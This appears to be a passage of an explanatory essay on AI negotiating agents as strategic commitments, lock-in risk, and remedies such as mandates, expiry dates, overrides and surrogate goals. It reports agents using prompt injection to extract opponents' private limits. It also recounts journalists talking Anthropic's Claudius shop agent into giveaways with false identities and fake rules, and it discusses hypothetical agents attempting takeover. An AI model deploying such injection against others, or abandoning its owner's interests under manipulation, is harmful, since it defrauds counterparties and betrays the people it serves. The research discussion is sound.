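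This is less of a problem for premise 1 than it seems, because the agents couldn't read one another's instructions. A tough agent had no way to prove that it would never give in, as with Katz's secret contracts. The tournament tested agents that acted tough, which opponents could mistake for a bluff.

Some agents did find a way to learn the other side's instructions. One of the most effective, Clubic reports, used *prompt injection* to get opponents to reveal private information. This means hiding commands in a message in the hope that the model reading it will obey them. Suppose Ana tells her agent to ask for 60 but accept 45. If Ben's agent can get hers to reveal this, Ben will offer 45. A device that contains only the number 60 has no lower figure to reveal, so an agent given less information can sometimes be a better commitment.

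### Telling an agent to be patient

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), supply-chain researchers Liang and Xu tested AI agents on a bargaining problem with a known theoretical solution. A buyer and a seller negotiate how many units the buyer will take and how much it will pay, and the buyer knows more than the seller about likely demand. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. They compared the results with a Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium, which describes how the two sides would bargain if each always chose its best reply and drew the right conclusions from the other's offers.

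The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time. The weakest models agreed too readily, accepting contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of their negotiations. The middle group did so in 0.6%, and the strongest models never did. Present-day agents with ordinary instructions therefore seem unlikely to end up in the deadlocks of premise 4, but Liang and Xu had not told any of them to insist on a fixed share.

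Researchers have tested a subtler way to make an agent firm, which is to make it more patient. Bargainers who can easily wait usually get better terms, because the other side concedes to avoid a delay. A person's patience depends on their circumstances, but the owner of an AI agent can tell it to act as if delay hardly mattered.

A standard model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein shows how much this could be worth. Ana and Ben take turns proposing how to divide 100, and Ana goes first. If *a* is the fraction of its value that a share keeps for Ana after each round of delay, and *b* is the same fraction for Ben, Ana's part of the total is:

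(1 − *b*) / (1 − *ab*)

If Ana and Ben each lose 10% of the value per round, *a* and *b* are both 0.9 and Ana gets about 53. If she tells her agent to act as if she loses only 2% per round, and Ben's agent knows this, *a* becomes 0.98 and she gets about 85. Ben can give his agent the same instruction, which returns the division to nearly 50–50.

Ana and Ben would now both have agents with little reason to hurry, although they themselves would still lose 10% a round by waiting. In theory this does no harm, because the first proposal is always acceptable. In Liang and Xu's experiments, though, agents took almost three rounds on average, against 1.25 in equilibrium. With two extra rounds, Ana and Ben would lose 19% of the total, but their agents would act as if the loss were only 4%.

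The patience settings had the largest effect on how the agents divided the gains. They explained 90% of the variation that the experiment's design could account for, though the best setting depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling. This is the clearest evidence that an owner can use instructions to an AI agent as a strategic commitment. But the researchers had told each agent the other's patience setting. A real company would have to convince its supplier that it had given its agent those instructions and wouldn't change them later.

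The split of the gains also varied by developer under the same instructions. When a model negotiated against a copy of itself, the buyer got an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. A firm that buys an AI negotiator may therefore be buying a bargaining policy that neither the firm nor the developer chose deliberately, and that thousands of other firms may also be using.

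### Talking an agent out of its prices

The strongest models in Liang and Xu's study never accepted a loss, but they negotiated with other models in an orderly game. People can apply other kinds of pressure. Anthropic reports that when it had a Claude model named Claudius run a small office shop, mischievous employees goaded the model into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

Anthropic later put a newer version of Claudius in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Globes' *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד* carries a reporter's account. When only a few employees were in the chat, an early version kept strictly to its rules. Then nearly 70 journalists joined and began to haggle. One exchanged more than 140 messages with Claudius to persuade it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then announced a free giveaway. Another cited a fake company rule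 and claimed Claudius was breaking it. The shop lost more than $1,000, even though a second AI agent was supervising it as chief executive. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) lists a PlayStation 5 and a live fish among the things the journalists talked Claudius into giving away.

The journalists changed Claudius's beliefs about what it was and what its owner wanted, rather than making it better offers. An agent that loyally follows its instructions can still fail in this way. A human shop assistant might fall for one such story, but would probably not listen to 70 people trying different ones for days.

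This was a single test, and Anthropic designed it to expose weaknesses. Stronger models may resist much better, as they did in Liang and Xu's negotiations. Still, an opponent who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. A language model that can lower its price is therefore currently a poor way to make a binding commitment, however firm its instructions. It would work much better if something outside the conversation blocked any deal below the limit.

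### What companies let agents do

Companies already put such controls on their agents, although they do it to avoid mistakes. In 2022, Walmart began using negotiating software from Pactum to renegotiate supplier contracts too small for its own staff to handle individually. Liang and Xu report that Walmart's agents now deal with thousands of suppliers, and that Boeing, BP and other large buyers use similar services from other companies. Alibaba offers agents that negotiate with suppliers, and its second-hand marketplace Xianyu has one that haggles for individual sellers.

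Consumer agents can spend their users' money too, but mostly at prices that someone else has set. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, which could order groceries and book flights by clicking through websites as a person would. Buying a ticket at the listed price binds the user without bargaining.

Corporate systems usually combine the model with approval rules, databases for checking costs and steps where a person has to sign. Liang and Xu left these out of their experiments to study the models alone, but they recommend automatic profit checks for the weaker models.

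A software check meant to block unprofitable contracts can easily become a bargaining demand. Suppose a supplier can make a part for €80 and a manufacturer would pay up to €100 for it. If each firm's software blocks only contracts that lose money, any price between €80 and €100 passes both checks. But suppose the supplier raises its minimum to €92 to strengthen its agent's position, and the manufacturer lowers its maximum to €88 for the same reason. No price then passes both checks, however skilfully the agents negotiate, and the firms together lose €20 of value on every part. Each firm can do this by changing one number, without a more advanced AI.

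A manager would probably notice the lost business and change the number back. Legal advice also encourages companies to keep people involved. Mayer Brown's *Contracting Opportunities And Challenges For Emerging Agentic AI Companies* (2026) warns developers that they may be held responsible for what their agents do. The law firm suggests attaching a schedule to each contract that lists the actions an agent may take, the systems it may use and when it needs human approval. It also says developers can limit their liability by requiring customers to review important decisions.

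Such a schedule protects the developer and its customer from each other. The supplier negotiating with the agent isn't a party to that contract and may never see it, so the limits in it don't make the agent's demands more credible.

### When an agent's deal binds its principal

An AI agent isn't an agent in the full legal sense, because software isn't a person and can't agree to take on legal duties. As Kolt explains, American common law defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under that person's control. Clubic makes the same point about French law, whose rules on acting for someone else date from 1804.

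Deals made by a program can still be binding. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, allows two programs to form a contract even if no person has reviewed the terms. The law can treat the program as a tool, so that when Ana's software accepts an offer, Ana has accepted it. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that the legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet". This is too strong a claim about how contracts form, but it is fair for the harder cases.

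The hardest cases involve agents that exceed their instructions. With a human agent, the outcome depends on what authority the principal gave and what the other party could reasonably believe about it. Suppose Ana hires a man to sell her bicycle and privately tells him to take no less than €300. He sells it to Ben for €250. If Ana had told Ben that the man was handling the sale, and Ben had no reason to suspect a limit, she will probably have to honour the deal because the man had what lawyers call *apparent authority*. If Ben knew about the €300 limit, he can't hold her to €250 unless she later approves the sale.

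If courts apply the same reasoning to AI agents, a secret limit won't protect Ana if someone talks her agent into a bad deal. A limit that Ben has seen would protect her and strengthen her bargaining position, because Ben would gain nothing by persuading the agent to go lower.

Many instructions to AI agents are also much vaguer than a minimum price. Kolt discusses a user who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on an online retail platform. The user hasn't said whether any platform will do, whether the agent can hire other agents, or when it has to ask for permission. The other side in a negotiation would have trouble telling which promises such an agent was authorized to make.

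### What signed mandates would change

Anthropic may be looking for a way to make that authority clear. In October 2026, the Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* reported that the company was consulting law firms about how its agents should negotiate. According to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, one idea is to give an agent a digitally signed document confirming its user's instructions and aims and the rules it must follow. Realtid compares this to a power of attorney. The Insider reports that Anthropic declined to comment, and the company may never adopt the idea.

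Whether the document works as a commitment depends mainly on who can read it. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic studia le regole per gli agenti AI che negoziano per te* suggests that agents could check one another's mandates and know the other side's exact limits. Ben's agent could then see Ana's signed minimum of €300 before making an offer. This would improve on every experiment described so far except Liang and Xu's, where the researchers vouched for the patience settings.

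A mandate could also protect an agent from false stories. If Claudius could have checked that only a signed document from its owner could change its prices, it would have had good reason to ignore the Soviet vending machine and the bogus company rule. But the signature would prove only what the owner had written, and the model would still have to understand the document and obey it. Realtid reports that Anthropic's researchers discuss certifying AI agents and testing whether an agent has understood its client. The second test might be useful because the book traders misjudged about four in ten of their owners' preferences.

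Even a perfectly obedient agent with a verified mandate would leave Ana free to change her mind. The mandate limits what the agent can sign, but Ana can still sign for €250 herself. Principals can usually also withdraw an agent's authority at any time. Unlike Schelling's board of directors, Ana could issue new instructions from her phone in a minute. If Ben knows this, he may wait for her to do it.

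Ana could also prepare two mandates. Her agent would show Ben the one with a minimum of €300 and, if he walked away, produce the other, which allowed €250. Ben would have reason to take the first mandate seriously only if he knew it was the only one. A public register could help by accepting only one mandate for each sale and refusing changes until a set date. If a separate signing device then rejected any contract that didn't fit the registered mandate, and Ana had no other way to sell the bicycle, her demand would be about as firm as a smart contract that controls its own signature.

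Today's agents aren't firm enough to count as commitments in this sense. Owners can replace their instructions, opponents can rarely verify those instructions, and determined people have persuaded at least one agent to abandon its prices. But each part needed to make agents firm enough is simpler than the language model that negotiates, and none requires an AI that can bind itself. Concerns about fraud and unauthorised spending could lead companies to build most of these parts.

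Readable mandates would at least make some conflicts easier to foresee. If Ana's agent and Ben's agent each had a signed mandate to accept no less than 60 out of 100, they could compare the documents and discover the conflict immediately. The outcome would then depend on how often an agent should consult the person it represents, another question Anthropic is reportedly considering. Requiring Ana's agent to consult her when the mandates conflict would prevent many deadlocks. But like any escape clause, this requirement would give Ben a reason to demand 60 and wait for Ana's agent to consult her.

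## Whether a delegated commitment would last, and how it can be kept open to revision

Ana can send her agent new instructions in a minute, so her demand for €300 will probably not outlast the sale of one bicycle. Early lock-in requires a demand that people fix now and that still holds when the stakes are enormous. This requirement, premise 5, is the weakest part of the argument, because owners can replace their software and voters their governments, and either may drop a policy that starts to cost them money.

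### The odds of survival

Nobody has measured how often principals revoke delegated demands, but suppose there is a 20% chance each year that somebody reverses a given commitment. The commitment then has about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of lasting ten years. If twenty principals each make such a commitment, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one lasts ten years is about 90%.

The twenty commitments probably would not fail independently. The firms might all buy their negotiating software from one supplier, which could remove the rule from all of them in a single update. A new law or a well-publicised disaster could also end all the commitments at once. If they always survived or failed together, the chance that any survived would drop back to 11%.

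The commitments would also differ in strength. Suppose ten of them have a 5% yearly chance of reversal and the other ten have a 35% chance, so the average is still 20%. About six would then last the decade, compared with about two if all twenty had a 20% chance. Nearly all those that last would come from the firmer ten, the ones people would find hardest to reverse later.

A commitment can survive without causing a catastrophe. A program that demands 60 does no great harm if it bargains only over small things, such as the price of a bicycle, or if its opponents are flexible, since a clash requires two firm demands. If the twenty commitments belong to ten pairs of rivals who bargain only within their pair, the chance that both commitments in at least one pair survive ten years is about 11%. If any two of the twenty could end up bargaining with each other, a clash is possible whenever at least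 two survive, and the chance of that is 65%. For a catastrophe, the two demands would still have to be incompatible and concern something important.

The yearly chance of reversal may also change. MacAskill (2025) describes "lock-in escape velocity" in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*. A government that can keep itself in power for ten years may use them to secure the next twenty, and then use those to secure another forty. Suppose a commitment's yearly chance of reversal starts at 20% and halves every year. The commitment then has a 65% chance of lasting ten years and almost the same chance of lasting forever. If the yearly chance stayed at 20%, the commitment would have about a one in 800 chance of lasting thirty years. Whether a commitment gets harder to reverse therefore matters more than how firm it is at the start.

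### How a policy could outlast its makers

A company that replaces its negotiating model will probably want the new one to keep whatever customers liked about the old one. It could train the new model on records of the old model's negotiations, and if the old model habitually demanded 60%, the new one would learn to do the same. Habits could also spread between companies. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, mention press reports that developers have trained commercial models on text from other, more powerful ones. But copying is imperfect, and in their experiments a model learned a bargaining behaviour better from its own earlier answers than from a different model's.

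A written specification could make the policy outlast any single model. Suppose Ana's company publishes the rules its agents follow, including the demand for 60%, so that customers and rivals know what to expect. Engineers then train each new model to follow the document, and other firms refer to it in their contracts. Changing the rule would then mean renegotiating those contracts. But critics can find and attack a published rule more easily than a habit a model has learned.

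Reputation gives the owner a reason to leave the rule alone, and a longer record of following it makes that reason stronger. If Ana has insisted on 60 for ten years, accepting 50 once would encourage everyone she deals with to ask for the same.

Treaties could preserve a policy across changes of government. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) suggests that two countries could have AI systems enforce a treaty indefinitely, provided each could verify that all the other's military and police AI was loyal to the treaty. The signatories' demands wouldn't clash with each other, since they have agreed on them, but they could clash with those of other countries. For example, two allies might bind themselves to claim 60% of the Moon's minerals together, while another alliance bound itself to claim 60% too.

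Rivals may also keep a policy that both regret, because each wants the other to back down first. While the important negotiation is still years away, waiting seems to do little harm. Two pricing programs can keep prices high because their owners profit from it, but Ana and Ben could stay in a position that will ruin them both.

In all these cases, people could still change the policy. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) calls a feature of the world locked in once there is much less uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run. By that definition, a demand that Ana's successors could drop, but predictably won't, can count as locked in.

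### What advanced AI would add

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI, which they define as AI able to do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would make possible far more durable institutions, which could pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years. They focus on whether such institutions would be feasible and say much less about whether anyone would want to build one.

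Finnveden and colleagues start with the reasons governments have not lasted. Foreign armies invade, as they did to end Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Leaders die and their successors have other ideas. New technology changes what people value, and soldiers or officials rebel. An institution staffed by loyal AI systems would have no succession problem and no officials who might turn against it. Death may matter less than it seems, though. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer.

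Digital storage also prevents small errors from building up. If an institution keeps three copies of a file, each with an independent 1% chance of damage, and trusts the majority, the chance of a wrong reading falls to about 0.03%. More copies reduce it further, and storing them in different places protects against fires and earthquakes.

However, knowing what a rule means in circumstances its makers never imagined is harder than remembering the number 60, which doesn't require AGI. In the gas-field example, somebody has to decide thirty years later whether the two parliaments' rule about one gas field also covers minerals on the Moon. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing an AI that has discussed many such cases with the institution's founders and understands what they wanted. If the AI systems doing the daily work drifted from their original goals, the institution could start up an unchanged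 copy of this adviser and ask it to judge. The institution could also brief several copies differently and follow the majority.

Such an adviser could as easily end a bad policy as preserve it. If the parliaments had wanted cheap heating, a faithful record of their wishes would be a good reason not to risk a war over the Moon. The danger is an institution that preserves the rule but ignores the reasons for it. Finnveden and colleagues note that a very conservative institution could even keep its AI systems away from any argument that might change their values.

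Their strongest claim also assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution, so no outsider can overthrow it. In the feared case, two rivals with incompatible demands have no such agreement, and either might force the other to change. Both demands could last only if neither side were strong enough to do this, perhaps because defence had become much easier than attack.

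AGI could also help rivals avoid conflict. Finnveden and colleagues point out that groups with different values could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise, which would make their promises to each other credible.

### How much time there is

If advanced AI can preserve a policy almost perfectly, a commitment made today only has to last until someone uses such an AI to preserve it. The table shows the chance that the commitment lasts that long for several waiting times, assuming an independent 20% chance of reversal each year.

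| Years until AI can preserve the policy | A single commitment survives | At least one of twenty survives |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 33% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 11% | 90% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 2% |

MacAskill wrote in October 2025 that AGI was likely to arrive in the next few years or decades, a range that covers every row of the table. AI has kept advancing rapidly in 2026, which makes the upper rows more relevant. A commitment might well last five years even if it would not last thirty.

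Rapid progress also leaves less time to make such commitments, and firms that replace their AI models every few months have frequent opportunities to drop an old rule. But a fixed-term commitment now spans more AI progress than it used to. A five-year contract could start with an agent that negotiates office supply purchases and end with one that negotiates the sale of the company.

Leaders might respond to rapid change by trying to stop it. Finnveden and colleagues expect AGI to speed up both technology and politics, so a person could live through many upheavals in a few years. Leaders who only wanted to stay safe and in office for the rest of their lives might therefore devote a lot of resources to stability. Once they had built the systems to maintain it, making their arrangements last far longer might take little more effort.

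Research on remedies has lagged behind the technology. Oesterheld and colleagues published their experiments in April 2026, but the models they tested included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which were already old. The Center on Long-Term Risk held a workshop in February 2026 on what AI companies could do, and in August planned to run a four-week online course to find more researchers. Future AI systems may do much of this research better, but they could apply the results only to commitments that can still be reversed.

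### Expiry dates

The simplest remedy is to let a commitment lapse unless somebody renews it. In the gas-field example, changing the rule takes a two-thirds majority, so just over a third of the members of parliament can keep it in force indefinitely. If the rule instead expired every five years and needed a simple majority to renew it, that minority could not keep it in force on its own.

An expiry date need not weaken a demand much. Suppose Ana's delegate is committed to demanding 60, and Ben can accept 40 now or get 50 once the commitment expires. If he loses 2 for each month of delay, he is better off waiting only if the commitment expires in less than five months. A six-month commitment is therefore as effective against him as a permanent one. Ana needs a longer commitment only if Ben loses less by waiting, and if he loses nothing, he will wait for any expiry date.

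Forethought cites the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 as a precedent. It provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the countries that signed it didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would turn out to be. This provision may have made the treaty possible.

Forethought also describes the drawbacks of an agreement that expires. If one side has become much stronger by the expiry date, it can demand better terms, and the weaker side loses the protection it wanted. Both sides can foresee this and may race to be the stronger one by that date. The race could destroy the agreement before it expires.

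MacAskill proposes short commitments that people can extend as they learn more. For example, the country leading in AI could pause development for a month and then decide whether to continue, or a global convention could spend a month writing a constitution that lasts a year. A reader of his post objected that a series of longer and longer constitutions could also gradually lead to lock-in. An expiry date prevents this only if people must actively decide whether to renew the commitment and are willing to let it lapse.

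### Overrides and what they cost

A rough calculation shows how much an override reduces a commitment's credibility. Ana's delegate is fixed on 60, and Ben is deciding whether to accept 40 or fix his own delegate on 60 and hope that she uses her override. He gets 60 if she does and nothing if she doesn't, so holding out is worthwhile only if he thinks the chance that she will back down is more than two in three. If he would lose 100 in a clash, the chance has to be more than seven in eight.

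Ana can keep an override and still have a credible demand, as long as Ben doesn't expect her to use it often. Since she would gain by using it in any clash, she might do better giving it to someone with different incentives, such as a court that would intervene only to prevent a disaster. Whoever holds the override must also notice the danger in time, as Ethereum's users did when they reversed the theft from The DAO.

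Another possibility is an override with two keys, one for Ana and one for Ben, which makes both delegates flexible at the same moment. Ben would gain nothing by waiting for Ana to back down, because she couldn't do it alone. After a clash, turning both keys would take each of them from nothing to 50, and neither would have to go first. But Ana and Ben would then have a strong reason to make their delegates inflexible, since even a clash would probably end in an equal split. They would need the keys much more often, and either could demand an extra payment before turning theirs.

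### Surrogate goals

Expiry dates and overrides make it easier to abandon a demand. A *safe Pareto improvement* can leave the demands as they are and reduce the harm when they conflict. One kind is a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal that a principal gives to an agent so that others will threaten that goal instead of something the principal values. Tobias Baumann proposed surrogate goals in 2017 in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*.

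Oesterheld and colleagues explain it with an example about advertising. Suppose Ben tells Ana's AI agent that he will spend $100 on advertisements attacking her business unless it leaves the local market. The agent might give in, or it might refuse and Ben might carry out the threat. Ana loses either way, and if Ben carries out the threat, he also wastes $100.

Ana therefore instructs her agent to care as much about Ben burning $100 as about Ben spending $100 on hostile advertisements. Ben can now threaten to burn the money instead, which costs him the same and is just as likely to work. If the agent refuses, Ben burns $100 and Ana's business is unharmed.

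Suppose the advertisements would have cost Ana $500 and her agent refuses 30% of the time. The surrogate goal saves her an average of $150 for each threat that Ben makes and is prepared to carry out. It doesn't help her in the other 70% of cases, when she still has to leave the market, so Ben has no motive to oppose it. Ana also doesn't have to work out how strong her position is, as she would if she tried to pay Ben to leave her alone.

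In the setup so far, Ben has no reason to prefer the harmless threat either. DiGiovanni suggests that the agent should care slightly more about the surrogate goal, so that a threat to burn $99 works as well as one to spend $100 on advertisements. If Ben isn't sure that the agent really cares about burning money, Ana could make the discount larger to compensate him for the risk.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could behave this way, using 101 scenarios that each contained an ordinary threat and an equally costly surrogate one. They first tried a prompt that explained the idea. They also tried *fine-tuning*, which means training a model further on examples, and a procedure with three separate prompts:

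1. A model decides whether the message contains a surrogate threat.
2. If it does, a model rewrites the message as the ordinary threat, so that burning $100 becomes spending $100 on advertisements.
3. A model that sees only the rewritten message decides whether to give in.

The separation matters because a model that knows the threat is harmless might be less willing to give in, in which case Ben would go back to threatening Ana's business.

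Fine-tuning matched the models' responses to ordinary threats most closely, the three-step procedure was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. Oesterheld and colleagues used another 1,216 scenarios to check whether the agents had started trying to prevent money from being burned even when nobody was threatening them. The chance that the agents acted to save the money changed by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points with the three-step procedure and about 9 with fine-tuning. With the simple prompt, it changed by more than 10 points when the models had to answer without reasoning first.

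These results show that a developer can build the behaviour with ordinary tools, even in models that are now old. But nobody played Ben, so the experiment didn't test whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal. The agents could also only give in or refuse. In a real dispute, Ana's agent might answer hostile advertisements with a campaign of its own, and it isn't clear what the matching response to burning money would be. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* adds that neither side may know how attractive a threat against one goal is compared with a threat against the other.

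### Renegotiation when demands of 50% and 80% collide

Unlike a surrogate goal, which changes what an agent cares about, a renegotiation program keeps the agent's goals and adds a second attempt at agreement if the first fails. DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which two AI agents negotiate over the values of a more powerful successor, and each will try to take over if they can't agree.

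Agent A plans to demand a 50% share for its values, whatever happens. Agent B plans to demand 80% and to set off a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so if both agents run these programs, B destroys everything.

Now each agent puts its plan inside a renegotiation program. A still demands 50% and B still demands 80%. When they fail to agree, each program checks whether the other is also a renegotiation program. Both are, so both propose attempting their takeovers without doomsday devices. The proposals match, so the programs carry them out. If either agent had sent an ordinary program, the other would have followed its original plan.

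The result is still a fight, and one agent may lose everything. But it is better for both than certain destruction, and neither had to lower its demand or accept the other's idea of fairness. Agents might find less violent alternatives, and DiGiovanni suggests they could simulate a war and honour the result. DiGiovanni compares such arrangements to the historical custom of settling a battle by single combat.

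However, each agent has to want this arrangement, and DiGiovanni describes three worries that could deter an agent from joining. The other agent might join and then bargain harder, because failure has become less dangerous. It might stay out and bargain harder against anyone who joins. Or the two might propose different improvements and fail to agree again.

To keep A from bargaining harder because it has joined, B could require that A's demand be the same whether or not B takes part. This might not be enough, since A could still raise its demand because it expects a safety net. Suppose A demands 60% whatever B does, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that B wouldn't join. Researchers disagree about whether B should also insist on ruling this out.

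DiGiovanni and colleagues gave conditions in 2024 under which agents would avoid all three problems. The 2026 agenda lists the assumptions that still need work, including that the agents choose their programs independently. DiGiovanni also reports that one of the 2024 algorithms is flawed because it offers its fallback deal unconditionally, which leaves a rival with little to lose by pushing harder. Making the offer conditional would probably fix this, but the researchers still have to check the details.

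Some improvements don't need programs that can read each other's code. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* describes one kind, disarmament, which is a promise not to take certain actions. In the example, B could promise never to use the doomsday device. That might also make B's 80% demand less frightening, so B would probably want something in return.

### How an early rule could block these remedies

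The gas-field rule could include another clause that makes each program look for a less harmful alternative to closing the valves, but only if the other state's program has the same clause. Each state would keep its demand. Adding the clause would be easy while the officials were still writing the rule. Thirty years later, it would require a two-thirds majority in both parliaments, and it would be impossible if the rule was built into sealed hardware.

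The officials may leave out a renegotiation program without being reckless, either because they have never heard of one or because they think a rule without exceptions sounds stronger. A rule made for a different purpose can do the same damage. For example, developers who forbid an AI to change its goals may also prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal.

The order of decisions matters too. Suppose Ana fixes her demand and later gives her agent a surrogate goal. Ben may suspect that she chose a high demand because she knew his threats would soon be harmless to her. He then has a reason to ignore the surrogate goal and keep threatening her business. If her agent instead adopts the surrogate goal before choosing the demand, having threats carried out still goes against its goals, so it has no reason to demand more than before. A firm demand made today could therefore undermine a surrogate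 goal adopted years later, even if nothing prevents the agent from adopting it.

DiGiovanni wants to collect examples of such mistakes and turn them into a checklist for AI systems and the people who oversee them. Companies could also include good explanations of safe Pareto improvements in their training data. These measures would take little effort. But DiGiovanni warns that trying to change how models bargain could have large and harmful side effects, and so prefers to correct clear errors in reasoning rather than change bargaining behaviour in general.

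### The case for binding deals made early

All these remedies treat an early commitment as a risk. Forethought's March 2026 paper argues that some early commitments are worth making because waiting would make the deal impossible, just as a homeowner can't insure a house against lightning after it has been struck.

In the paper's numerical example of its proposed deal between the United States and China, each country has a 50% chance of becoming completely dominant. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1 unit. Each country values every tenfold increase equally, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The gamble is then worth the same to each country as a guaranteed 100 units, which is halfway between 1 and 10,000 in tenfold steps, whereas an even split would give each country 5,000.

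The deal gets harder to reach as the uncertainty disappears. At even odds, each country would accept anything above 100 units, which leaves 9,800 to share out. If the United States had a 99% chance of winning, only 879 units would be left after each side got the minimum it would accept. The United States would refuse an even split once its chance rose above about 92%. Forethought also shows that, under these assumptions, the expected gain from a deal shrinks over time whatever the starting odds.

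Forethought suggests that each side could enforce the deal by giving authority to AI systems programmed to retaliate against violations, even after retaliation had stopped making sense. These systems could retaliate in proportion to the violation, which would make them far less crude than the Soviet Dead Hand. The two countries might also build a joint military force controlled by AI systems designed to uphold the treaty.

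These are the same kinds of machines that raise the concern about early lock-in. The main difference is that the two countries would agree on the terms before binding themselves, so they would not start with incompatible demands. They could still disagree later about what counted as a violation. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of the paper, objected that powerful parties have often broken their promises. Machines that bound the countries more firmly would address that objection, but they would also make any mistake in the treaty harder to correct.

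Forethought takes the danger of mistakes seriously. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the nation's wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they almost immediately sold their vouchers for very little, and a few insiders became enormously rich. People who sign away resources in space could make the same mistake on a larger scale.

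The paper therefore proposes guardrails, mainly for deals between private individuals. People might have to pass a demanding test showing that they understand what they are signing. A deal could include a clause that voids it if a future AI model the parties agreed on concludes that the terms were unwise given what the parties knew at the time. Society could also stop anyone from committing more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources.

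States would have no higher authority to set a test, but they could write the other limits into a treaty or a delegate's instructions. A voiding clause is an override controlled by a third party, so neither state could use it simply because it was losing. A cap would work even if all the other safeguards failed. If the two states with the gas field had allowed their programs to bargain over no more than a tenth of any new resource, nine-tenths of the Moon's minerals would still be open to negotiation after a deadlock. But the cap would offer little protection if the programs could respond to the deadlock by closing the pipeline or starting a war, so the states would have to limit threats as well as demands.
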